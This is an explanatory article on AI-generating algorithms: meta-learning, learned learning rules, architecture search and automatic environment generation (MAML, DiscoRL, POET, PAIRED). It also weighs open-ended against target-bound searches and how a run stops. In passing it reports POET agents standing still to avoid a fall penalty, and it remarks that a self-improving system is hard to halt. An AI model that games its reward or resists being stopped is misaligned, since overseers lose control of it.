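# AI-generating algorithms: should they run open-endedly or stop at a target?

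## What is an AI-generating algorithm, and must it run for ever?

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is a program meant to produce general AI by learning what researchers now design by hand: a neural network's architecture, its learning rule, and the environments it trains in. General AI means, roughly, AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, introduced the term in 2019. The term refers to a research programme more than to any existing software.

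The program that does the searching (the "generator") is distinct from the AI it produces, so one can ask whether the generator itself should ever stop. Clune's definition allows it either to halt once it has produced general AI or to keep producing new things indefinitely.

### The manual path and the alternative

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) contrasted AI-generating algorithms with what he called the manual path, which he thought most of the field was following without saying so. On the manual path, researchers first look for the building blocks of intelligence, such as attention mechanisms, memory modules and good ways of setting a network's initial weights. Then some group has to combine them into one machine. Clune's list of candidate blocks, which he described as very partial, has nearly sixty entries, many with several variants.

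He called combining the blocks a Herculean task and complained that researchers rarely mention it. Blocks interact, so a memory module that works well in one network may fail in another. A machine made of dozens of opaque learned parts is also very hard to debug. The successful attempts he knew of had combined between six and thirteen blocks. Combining all of them might take a large team years, something like the Apollo programme, but the field rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

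The alternative is to have a program find both the blocks and the way they fit together. Clune expected this to work mainly because learned systems had replaced hand-designed ones before. In computer vision, researchers first wrote whole systems by hand. Later they hand-designed only the features, such as edge and texture detectors, and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything from the images, and these fully learned systems performed better. By 2019 researchers had begun to automate the design of the networks too, and a search algorithm had designed the one with the best score on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. Clune expected the trend to extend to the other components of machine learning. He added that a generator can use whatever computing power becomes available, and that methods that can do this have tended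 to do better in the long run, a point he credits to the AI researcher Richard Sutton. He also noted that natural evolution has already produced general intelligence once.

The historical argument has a weakness. In vision and architecture search, accuracy on labelled images was a score that settled which of two designs was better. General intelligence has no agreed score, and Clune himself wrote that the problem of defining and measuring it has eluded scientists and philosophers for centuries. Without such a score, it will be hard to aim a program at general AI or to tell when it has succeeded.

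Clune thought the AI-GA path was more likely to produce general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain. He expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term because it needs far less computation. He argued that even a 1 to 5 per cent chance of the AI-GA path getting to general AI first would justify more money than it was receiving.

Large language models have since blurred the contrast. They are built from a fairly short list of hand-designed parts and learn most of what they can do from data, so they are neither the many-part machine Clune feared nor the output of a program that invented its own training environments. Clune had allowed for such a case, writing that if a few simple principles turned out to suffice, the result would look more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering. That standard is rather generous to AI-GAs. In a later lecture, *Open-ended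 Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune treats large pretrained models and the human data behind them as a shortcut. A generator that starts from what people have written and filmed does not have to repeat evolution on a planet-sized computer.

### Loops and pillars

The basic technique is meta-learning, which trains a system to get better at learning new tasks. In an inner loop, a learner practises one task, such as getting through a maze. An outer loop measures how well or how quickly the learner improved and changes something about it, such as its starting weights, so that it learns better in the next round. In *Getting AI to create itself*, a magazine article built around an interview with Clune, Heaven (2021) compares the outer loop to a school inspector who watches many teachers, checks whose pupils score best, and adjusts the teaching methods.

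Clune expects the outer loop to be slow and to need a lot of data, but he accepts this because the learner it produces may be fast and need little data. Evolution took an enormous number of lifetimes to produce humans, who can learn to recognize a new disease from a handful of cases. Clune objects to the label "evolutionary approach", however, because gradient-based methods can also drive the outer loop.

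He divides the work into three "pillars". The first is designing architectures automatically, in which a search process proposes network layouts and keeps those that learn well. The second is learning the learning rules, in which the outer loop shapes how the network changes with experience. The third is generating environments automatically, in which the program creates its own tasks, defines success in each, and orders them so that a beginner can learn. People still choose some of the raw materials, such as the kinds of artificial neuron the search may use.

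Clune thought that generating environments was the least studied of the pillars and probably the hardest. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still organises the field by his pillars and describes research on environments as very sparse. However, it takes that judgement from the same source as the pillars, so it provides little evidence about later research. Clune's lecture lists several environment generators built since 2019.

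The choice between pursuing a target and running open-endedly arises in generating environments. In what Clune calls the target-task approach, the generator makes environments that raise a learner's performance on one task fixed in advance. In the open-ended approach, it keeps adding new environments, along with agents that can cope with them, in the hope that general AI will eventually appear among those agents. Clune considers the target-task approach practical when the learner has only a little left to learn, but he favours the open-ended approach for something as remote as general AI.

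### Halting on success, or making music for ever

Clune's preference is a bet about what will work, not part of the definition. At the end of his discussion of environments, he treats building an AI-GA and building an open-ended algorithm as separate grand challenges, and he gives an example of each without the other. An AI-GA could have the target of passing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it take it for a human. That program would halt once it produced general AI, Clune writes, "because it would have no other goal to optimize for". An open-ended program could also generate musical innovations endlessly without ever producing general AI.

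With two more examples, one for each remaining combination, the possibilities fill a square.

| | Produces general AI | Does not produce general AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended** | Natural evolution, which produced human minds and has carried on since | A program that generates new kinds of music for ever |
| **Not open-ended** | A generator aimed at the Turing test, which halts when its product passes | A network that learns to write practice data for a digit-reading student network |

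Of these four things, only evolution and the network in the bottom right-hand corner exist. Clune and his colleagues built the network and named it a generative teaching network. It generates training images for a student network, and the researchers test the student on real handwritten digits and use the result to improve the teacher. A human would not recognise the images as digits, yet the student learned four times faster from them than from real ones. The target-task approach works here, on a task that is small and easy to score.

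The Turing-test generator and the endless composer are thought experiments. They show that neither property implies the other, but not which combinations anyone could build. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) had already imagined programs that produce new forms of music and art without end, and had described open-endedness as a possible route to AI but a broader quest than AI. They also contrasted ordinary machine-learning runs, which end when they find a solution or fail to, with evolution, which has kept producing new forms for several billion years, a span they consider close enough to never ending.

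Clune's reason for the halt applies only when the target has a threshold. The Turing test is pass or fail, so a program whose target is an AI that passes it has nothing left to optimise once it produces one. A program that searches for the fastest-walking robot also has a definite target, but no speed completes the search, so the program can keep finding small improvements until somebody switches it off.

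### What guides a search and what ends it

What guides a search and what ends it are separate design choices. The first determines which candidates the program keeps and builds on. The second determines whether the run ends when it reaches a threshold, when it uses up its budget, when a person decides to stop it, or never. Clune's two examples vary both choices at once, so readers may wrongly conclude that a search with a target must stop and that a search for novelty cannot.

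In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their method, novelty search, scores each robot by how far its finishing point lies from those of other robots, past and present. Robots that finish somewhere unusual become the parents of the next ones. The score that guides the search doesn't depend on the exit, but, as Lehman and Stanley point out, the program still has to check every candidate against the goal to know when to stop. The run ends when a robot finishes within five units of the exit, or after 250,000 trials if none does.

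The exit thus helps determine when this search ends but doesn't guide it. Lehman and Stanley also ran a rival version with the same stopping conditions, which scored robots by how close to the exit they finished. In a later series of runs, they kept novelty as the guide, with a coarser record of where the robots finished, but changed the stopping conditions. They restarted any run that had failed after 500,000 trials, and kept restarting until a robot reached the exit.

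This arrangement suits a maze because anyone can define reaching the exit in advance. Nobody can yet do the same for general AI, and Clune counts it in favour of the open-ended approach that it needs no definition or measure, because "we will know it when we see it". Taken literally, that is a stopping rule in which human judgement replaces the five-unit threshold. A generator would keep inventing environments and agents without scoring the agents for general intelligence. People would examine the results from time to time, and could end the run when they judged that an agent was generally intelligent. The search would be open-ended, but the run could still stop. This rule is weak because it depends on somebody looking at the right moment and judging well without a measure, and Clune himself warns that the first scientist to succeed may realise it only afterwards.

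People can also guide the process without setting an endpoint. In Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory, visitors pick the computer-generated images they like at each step, and the program breeds new images from them. No particular image completes the project. Stanley and his co-authors cite its growing archive of insects, animals and faces as a hint of open-endedness.

An open-ended generator still needs a rule for which new environments to keep, and Clune admitted in 2019 that he did not know what the rule should be. Peng (2021), in *A Brief Survey of Associations Between Meta-Learning and General AI*, doubts that unbounded generation would yield the tasks a learner most needs, and lists other settings, in which tasks vary within bounded cycles or change in step with the learner's progress. These are choices about how to guide the search, and any of them could be combined with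 any way of ending the run.

Leaving out the stopping rule does not make a program open-ended. Stanley and colleagues observed that the novelty-driven programs of their day stopped producing anything interesting within days of launch, because their worlds offered so few possibilities. A robot in a maze, for example, can reach only a limited number of places. Open-endedness is the capacity to keep producing things that are new and worth learning from, and a generator can have that capacity even if someone eventually switches it off.

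In May 2026, Recursive Superintelligence launched with $650 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). Clune is one of its founders. The company's announcement, which The Decoder quotes, says that the "fastest path to superintelligence" is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. That sentence includes a goal and a search method, but no condition for ending the search.

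*Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* also points to a change in the idea since 2019. In it, Clune uses "self-improving AI" as another name for AI-generating algorithms. In the Turing-test example, the generator and its product were separate programs, so the generator could halt and leave a finished AI behind. A system that improves itself is both generator and product. Halting the generator then means keeping the AI from changing itself any further, which is harder than letting a search program exit.

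## How can learning rules and network designs be learned?

Two of Clune's three pillars, architectures and learning rules, concern the learner itself. Researchers have worked on both for decades. Most of the methods nest one optimisation problem inside another.

### One optimisation inside another

Let φ stand for whatever the outer loop may change, such as a network's starting weights or its learning rule. For each task T, the inner loop begins with φ, practises on some examples, and ends with adapted weights θ′. The outer loop looks for the φ that gives the best results after practice:

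minimise over φ the average, across tasks T, of L(θ′(φ, T); T)

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the adapted learner does on the task. The outer loop computes it on examples that the inner loop did not practise on. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* puts the field's main algorithms into this form and also keeps some tasks out of the outer loop altogether, to test whether the learner has become better at learning or only good at the tasks it practised.

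Clune divides methods for learning a learning rule into two families. One keeps an ordinary learning algorithm and learns the initial weights it starts from. The other trains a network that does the learning itself. In theory, either family can represent any learning algorithm, so the choice depends on which works better in practice.

### Learning where to start

The best-known member of the first family is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent would produce a good network for any task in a family. Gradient descent is the standard way to train networks. It works out which direction of change in the weights would reduce the loss fastest, and moves them a little that way. One round of MAML goes as follows:

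1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. For each task, copy the shared starting weights θ and improve the copy with a gradient step on a few examples: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient and α is the step size.
3. Measure the loss of each improved copy on fresh examples from its task.
4. Adjust θ, the shared start, to reduce the sum of those losses.

The published pseudocode repeats these steps "while not done" and leaves the user to decide when that is.

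An example with one weight and two tasks shows how this differs from ordinary training. Task A has the loss ½(θ−0)², so its best weight is 0. Task B has the loss ½·4(θ−1)², so its best weight is 1, and an error of a given size produces four times as much loss as in task A. Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. The derivative of that sum is θ + 4(θ−1), which is zero at θ = 0.8. This is closer to task B's best weight because errors on B add more to the total loss.

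MAML minimises the losses as they stand after one step of learning, here with α = 0.2. On task A the gradient is θ, so the step leads to θ − 0.2θ = 0.8θ and removes only a fifth of the error. On task B the gradient is 4(θ−1), so the step removes four fifths of the error and leaves 0.2(θ−1). The losses after the step are therefore:

- Task A: ½(0.8θ)² = 0.32θ²
- Task B: ½·4(0.2(θ−1))² = 0.08(θ−1)²

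The derivative of their sum is 0.64θ + 0.16(θ−1), which is zero at θ = 0.2. Before any learning, the total loss at this weight is 1.30, compared with 0.40 at the jointly trained weight. After one step on each task, the total is 0.064 when starting from θ = 0.2 and 0.208 when starting from the jointly trained weight. Gradient descent removes most of the error on task B in that step, so starting far from B's solution adds little to the final loss. It makes slower progress on task A, so the starting point has to be closer to A's solution.

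The step size determines how far the start shifts. With α = 0 there is no inner learning, and MAML reduces to joint training. At α = 1/7 the best start is halfway between the tasks. At α = 0.25 a single step solves task B, so the best start is task A's solution. Larger steps overshoot on B, and by α = 0.4 the best start is back at 0.8. So MAML favours whichever task the inner rule learns more slowly, and here people chose both the rule and its step size.

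In *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) proved something similar for linear regression with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, where "hard" means that gradient descent converges slowly. MAML requires more computation than ordinary training. It performs much better only if the tasks differ in hardness and the solutions of the hard tasks lie close together, far from the centre of the easy tasks' solutions.

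Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves of varying height and phase. A network trained jointly on all the waves could not adapt to a new wave from a few points, because it had been trained on different outputs for the same inputs. The network trained with MAML adapted from those few points and also continued the curve into a region where it had been given none. On MiniImagenet, a set of small photographs, the task was to tell five unfamiliar classes apart after seeing one labelled image of each. MAML reached 48.7 per cent accuracy, against 28.9 per cent for a conventionally pretrained network and 20 per cent for guessing.

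Step 4 requires differentiating through the gradient step in step 2, which takes a lot of computation. Finn and colleagues also tried leaving out the second derivatives, which made the computation about a third faster and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the two-task example, the same shortcut would move the start from 0.2 to 0.5, so it is not always harmless. They suggest that it works for their networks because these are locally almost linear.

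### Learning without changing the weights

The second family is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-written learning algorithm with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each moment to the next. While the network works on a task, its weights stay fixed, and it stores what it learns about the task in its activations, the signals passing through it.

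To train such a network, the outer loop draws a task, such as a random maze, and runs the network in it for several episodes. At every step the network receives its latest observation, action and reward, and a flag marking the end of an episode. Its internal state carries over between episodes in the same maze and is reset for a new one. A conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes in a maze. Because the maze varies, the network has to explore early and then use what it found to score well. This behavior amounts to a learning algorithm, produced by training rather than written by hand.

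Duan and colleagues compared RL² with human-designed methods on bandit problems, in which a player has a fixed number of pulls on several slot machines with unknown odds and must divide them between trying machines out and playing the best one so far. With 50 machines and 10 pulls, RL² won 6.8 times on average, against 6.5 for the Gittins index, a classic method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 500 pulls on 50 machines, RL² averaged 439 wins and the Gittins index 464. On randomly generated decision problems with several states, RL² likewise beat the designed methods when it had ten episodes but did worse than the best of them when it had a hundred.

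They then trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent the better algorithm, but the outer loop had failed to find it. This is a problem for any AI-generating algorithm, because a proof that a network can represent every learning algorithm doesn't guarantee that a search will find a good one.

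In the mazes, the best agent averaged 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. It sometimes forgot where the target was and started exploring again. Agents from other training runs did much worse. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes the progression from RL² to DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent.

### Searching for network designs

Architecture search applies the two loops to the layout of a network. People specify which layers and connections are allowed. A program proposes a layout, trains the network, scores it on examples held back from training, and uses the score to choose the next layout. The inner loop takes most of the computation because each candidate must be trained before it can be scored.

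Clune acknowledged in 2019 that searching for network designs took a lot of computing power, but so did training deep networks in 2010, and he expected growing computing power to make such searches routine. He also pointed to surrogate models, which estimate how well a design will perform without fully training it.

Language models have since been used for part of this work. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) describes several such methods. In one, a language model edits the code that defines a network, replacing the random changes used in older evolutionary searches. In others, the model proposes layers and connections directly. A model that works only from a prompt can propose networks whose parts do not fit together, which wastes the testing budget. The paper's remedy is to train the model further on automatically generated examples of valid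 code.

The newest variant designs and trains a network at the same time. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a training run. It inspects the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture. The company calls architecture "the last hand-designed piece", which overlooks the learning rules.

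### A learning rule discovered by machine

The most ambitious learned rule so far is DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind. It follows *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. That paper called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function, which estimates future reward.

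A conventional algorithm specifies what the agent should predict and uses a formula to correct the predictions. As Oh, Kemaev and colleagues explain in *disco rl* (2025), the web page for their *Nature* article, DiscoRL replaces the formula with a second neural network, the meta-network. The agent outputs its action probabilities and extra numbers that have no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes these outputs and the rewards as input and determines how the agent should change its outputs.

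The meta-network starts out random, so the updates it produces are random too. It is used to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment. The researchers estimate how well the agents perform after their updates, then differentiate back through those updates to work out how to change the meta-network. After this process, they freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

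Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of unseen games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat the state of the art or was competitive with it, and that it improved with more, and more varied, environments. Some of the unlabelled numbers carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. Gaspard (2026), whose *GREMLIN* is a small-budget experiment with the same method, reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores.

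Results from later tests are more mixed. Gaspard trained small agents on six tasks with Disco103 and with DQN, a human-designed algorithm from the 2010s. DQN did better on four, including a lunar-landing game on which it scored 188 to Disco103's 94. Gaspard's agents had far smaller networks than those in DeepMind's discovery process, and only 4 million steps to learn, compared with 20 to 200 million. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the rule performs at the scale it was made for, but they show that it is not always the best choice.

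Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined how Disco103 works. Its meta-network has its own memory, which builds up over an agent's lifetime. When Luo erased this memory after every update, the range of reward sizes over which agents could master a simple catching game shrank from six orders of magnitude to three, so the learned memory helps agents handle different reward sizes. In another test, Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions after it had learned the game. DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103 when both had a store of past experience of the same size. Disco103 had appeared to recover better before the sizes were matched, but that advantage came from the size of the store, which people chose.

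### Language models as algorithm designers

DiscoRL's rule consists of many numerical weights, but a language model can write a learning algorithm as ordinary code, which people can read and analyze. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did this for games with hidden information, such as poker, using AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that evolves programs.

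The search started from a human-designed family of methods called counterfactual regret minimisation. In these methods, a program plays against itself many times and records its regret for each decision, meaning how much better each alternative would have done. It then chooses the alternatives with the most accumulated regret more often, and its final strategy is an average over all the rounds. AlphaEvolve gave the code for a standard version to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for changes that would improve its results. AlphaEvolve then ran each new version on four small games and measured exploitability, the average amount that players could gain by switching to their best reply. Working versions joined a population, and the better ones were more likely to be chosen as parents of later versions.

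The resulting algorithm had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games and was among the top three on all of them, though the search had used only four of the games. One of its techniques was to leave the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average, so that early, erratic play didn't affect the final strategy.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. Some of the more elaborate parts helped mainly on the four training games. Compared with the full algorithm, a simpler version with three core ideas typically had about six times the exploitability on those games, but about a quarter less on the test games. The search had found good ideas but had also fitted its algorithm too closely to its few examples, and people had to work out which parts were which.

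Other systems write optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPAL, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 monitors a single training run and rewrites the optimiser's code as the run proceeds. The agent keeps nothing from one run to the next, so its knowledge of optimisers comes from the language model.

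OPAL often did better than a standard recipe that nobody had tuned for the task. For example, a small Amharic language model reached 83.48 bits per sentence with the official recipe and 81.11 with OPAL (lower is better). But trying several learning rates with the official recipe, without any agent, brought the result to 80.89. Starting from that tuned recipe, OPAL reached 80.73. Adjusting a single number therefore gave most of the improvement, though it took several training runs instead of one.

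### What people still supply

| Method | What the search finds | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| **MAML** | Starting weights | The family of tasks, the loss, the network, gradient descent as the inner rule |
| **RL²** | Weights of a recurrent network | The family of tasks, the rewards, the number of episodes, the outer learning algorithm |
| **Architecture search** | A network layout | The menu of parts, the data, the training method, the score |
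| **DiscoRL** | A network that teaches agents | The environments and their rewards, the length of the agents' lives, the computing budget |
| **AlphaEvolve on games** | Code for three parts of an algorithm | The rest of the algorithm, the four training games, the score, the 1,000 rounds |
| **OPAL** | Optimiser code during one run | The network, the data, the loss, the starting recipe |

Even systems with fewer fixed parts need considerable preparation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that evolve an optimiser "from zero" and edit their own instructions, but people still give them a working template, a set of test problems and a limit of 100 rounds.

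All these searches optimize a score that people chose, and in practice they stop when the budget runs out. None has a threshold at which its product counts as finished, so they are more like the program that looks for the fastest-walking robot than the one that halts when its product passes the Turing test.

### Do learned parts replace designed ones?

The transformer fits poorly with Clune's argument that learned components eventually beat designed ones. In this network layout, each piece of a text can draw directly on other pieces, however far apart they are. Researchers at Google designed it by hand in 2017, two years before Clune's paper. Large language models still use a modified form of it, although researchers have had years to look for a successor through architecture search, with far more computing power than Clune could count on in 2019.

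Optimisers have a similar history. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the human-designed optimiser AdamW was the unchallenged default for nearly a decade. Its first serious challenger was Muon, also designed by people, which the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 have adopted. An automated search had meanwhile found Lion, an optimiser whose update rule is short enough for people to read and analyse, but it did not displace AdamW. Luo notes that reinforcement learning for language models still uses human-designed objectives such as PPO and GRPO. Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1987 on machines that learn how to learn, so he has reason to emphasise their success. Yet in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) says that humans invented the most widely used learning algorithms.

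One likely reason is that a search has to test thousands of candidates, so it tests them on small models and short runs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that an optimiser discovered this way may not transfer to training a full-sized language model. The overfitted game algorithm is a mild example of the same problem. A search keeps whatever scores best, whereas human designers, who also experiment on small models, can choose a simple rule that they have reason to think will generalise.

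It can also be unclear what counts as beating a human-designed part. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW, two human-designed optimisers, on small models. Muon did better in every main comparison that gave both the same amount of data. When they were compared on training time, Muon did better on images and AdamW on language. AdamW also lost less performance when its setting was chosen at random. Somebody would have to decide which of these measures a search for a better optimiser should use.

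The computer-vision precedent may also support less than Clune took from it. In computer vision, learning replaced hand-written knowledge about images, such as what an edge looks like. The transformer and AdamW contain almost no such knowledge. They are general-purpose tools that let a network learn nearly anything, and such designs may be harder to improve on. DiscoRL is the best evidence against this, because a learning rule is also a general-purpose tool, and DiscoRL's learned rule beat human-designed ones on its benchmarks.

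The systems of 2026 suggest a weaker claim, that automated search improves on human designs when it starts from them. AlphaEvolve began with a published algorithm, and OPAL did best when it began with a tuned recipe. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent ran more than 40 experiments with variations on Muon and improved on its perplexity (a measure of how well a language model predicts text) by about 5 per cent. These results are hard to classify as learned or designed, since the language models had already been trained on the human literature. Clune wrote "eventually" without giving a date, so the continued use of the transformer does not refute him. But the transformer has lasted nine years, which is a long time in this field, and a forecast that general AI will come from learned machinery needs more support than the history of computer vision.

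Clune observed that meta-learning shifts human work from designing the learning algorithm to designing the environments in which it develops. Gaspard tried to avoid that work too by replacing DiscoRL's human-made games with sixteen generated by random neural networks. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with an untrained one on all 26 test games, but the rule did worse than DQN on all six that people had designed. Gaspard could not tell whether the rule had been trained too briefly or the random games were too similar.

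## How can training environments be generated automatically?

Random games like Gaspard's are very easy to make, but a learner may gain little from them. A useful generator has to find environments that teach a particular learner something at its current stage. Clune doubted that people could write all of these by hand. People would have to choose the right environments and put them in the right order, which depends on what the learner can already do.

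Researchers had hoped to avoid this work by letting agents compete, so that each agent would face harder problems as the others improved. Self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself, has produced Go programs that beat the best human players. But the board and the rules stay the same in self-play, and only the opponents change. Clune pointed out that no amount of Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, and he wanted the program to change the environment itself.

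### What should the generator be rewarded for?

An environment includes a reward for the learner, such as points for getting out of a maze. The program that generates environments needs a separate reward that measures how good each environment is for learning. Clune called the choice of this reward a wide open question, and it is much of the reason he thought this pillar was the hardest.

One could reward the generator for making its learners more intelligent. But even with an agreed measure of intelligence, the reward would be useless at the start. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman of trying to breed intelligent life from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would score zero, so there would be no basis for choosing between them.

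Clune tentatively proposed rewarding an environment that meets two conditions:

- Agents that come from earlier environments learn to do well in it faster than agents that start from scratch.
- Those agents do have something to learn there, so it is neither too easy nor too hard for them.

The first condition favours environments that share some structure with earlier ones, such as the same laws of physics. Without it, a generator could keep producing arbitrary puzzles that are hard but unrelated to one another. The second condition rules out environments that agents have already mastered. Clune had not tested the proposal and expected that none of his ideas would simply work.

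Both conditions concern only whether an agent can learn something, not whether it is worth learning. A generator could satisfy them with a long series of slightly different block-stacking tasks. Clune recognised the related problem of keeping the environments relevant to the world people live in, but did not solve it.

### POET and the obstacle courses

Clune and his colleagues at Uber AI Labs had already built a generator with a simpler rule, called *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019). Its environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses, and its agents are small neural networks that control a two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or wasting effort, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

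POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network. It then repeats four operations:

1. **Mutate.** At intervals, POET picks courses whose agents score at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies, for example with wider gaps or taller stumps.
2. **Filter.** It tries an existing agent on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones.
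3. **Train.** Each course has its own agent, and POET keeps improving that agent on that course. The training method tests 512 slightly different versions of the network's weights and moves the weights towards the versions that scored better.
4. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tries the agents from all the other courses on each course. If one of them does better than the resident agent, a copy of it takes over.

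In the main experiments, POET kept 20 courses active and dropped the oldest to make room for new ones. It uses a filter in place of a reward for the generator, and people chose the filter's limits of 50 and 300.

Wang and colleagues tried to train new agents directly on some of the hard courses that POET had produced and solved, using the same training method and making five attempts at each course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 needed. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, which avoided the penalty for falling.

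A fairer comparison was with a curriculum aimed directly at a target course. It began with flat ground and made the obstacles gradually more like the target's, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. This often worked for the easiest of three groups of courses but fell well short on the two harder groups. The hardest courses had gaps at least twice as wide as those in the standard version of the walking task, and ground at least 4.5 times as rough.

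Transfers seem to explain much of the difference. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where it scored 349, against 309 for the kneeling agent after the same amount of training. The kneeling agent never learned to stand on flat ground, even after 3,000 more iterations of training there. About half of all attempts to replace a course's current agent with a transferred one succeeded. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without transfers, it solved no courses of the hardest kind.

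These results are limited evidence about reaching a chosen target, because Wang and colleagues selected the test courses from those that POET had already solved, so POET could not fail the comparison. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. The rival curriculum also received only as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses and agents that led to the target. This count excludes the steps POET spent on all the other branches, which it had to explore because it had no way to predict which would be useful. The experiment does show that an indirect route can reach some hard courses when two direct methods fail.

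The paper's full title refers to "endlessly" generating environments, but each run had a fixed number of iterations, up to 25,200, and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The courses could combine five kinds of obstacle in many ways, but they could not include other features, such as doors or lakes, or other tasks, such as chess.

*Enhanced POET* (2020) addressed part of this limitation. It replaced the short list of numbers that described each course in the original POET with a small neural network that drew the terrain, which allowed far more varied shapes. It also counted a course as new if the existing agents ranked differently on it than on other courses, rather than if its measurements differed. This test would work in domains with no gaps or stumps to measure. Enhanced POET kept producing and solving new courses after the original had slowed down, but its agents still learned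 only to walk over rough ground.

### Generating data for one fixed task

The generative teaching network (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019, *Generative Teaching Networks*) belongs to the same pillar but pursues a target. It generates practice data for a student network that learns to read digits. Because there is a target, the student's score on real digits could serve as the generator's reward, which avoided the problem of how to define one.

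The generator turns random numbers and a label, such as "7", into an image. A new student with random weights trains on 32 batches of 128 images and is then tested on real digits. Because every step is differentiable, the outer loop can work backwards from the student's errors, through its training, to the generator's weights, and adjust them to improve the next student's performance. POET has no equivalent calculation, so it has to try random changes.

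Such and colleagues compared a generator that produced new images endlessly with versions that learned a fixed set of 4,096. For this narrow target, the endless generator did worst. The best version learned a fixed set and also fixed the order in which the student saw the images.

The method also made architecture search faster. Such and colleagues used generated images to screen 800 random network designs for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. The search took two thirds of a day on one graphics processor, compared with ten days for a search that used real images. The best networks from the two searches had similar error rates, 3.84 and 3.88 per cent.

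Such and colleagues report that the generated digits look unrealistic but that people can often recognise them. Clune described the digits as unrecognisable, but it is the CIFAR10 images that resemble nothing. The generator is rewarded only for the student's test score, so its training does not favour realistic images.

This approach needs an existing test, and there is none for general AI. Clune suggested using the same kind of network inside POET, with each network specifying one environment. Since a large enough network can in principle produce any data, the networks could generate more than obstacle courses. He called an encoding that can express every possible environment "Darwin Complete", but admitted that searching so large a space might be intractable.

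### Regret as a measure of a good environment

POET needs hand-set limits to decide whether a course is too hard. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) replaced these limits with a comparison between two agents. They also objected that POET wastes computation by making many environments, testing agents in all of them and throwing most away.

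Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train. The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same environments. The adversary builds the environments, and its reward is the regret:

Regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

Here θ stands for the settings of the environment, such as where the walls are, and U is the total reward that an agent collects there. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. Some invented numbers for four mazes show the effect:

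| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to walk round | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

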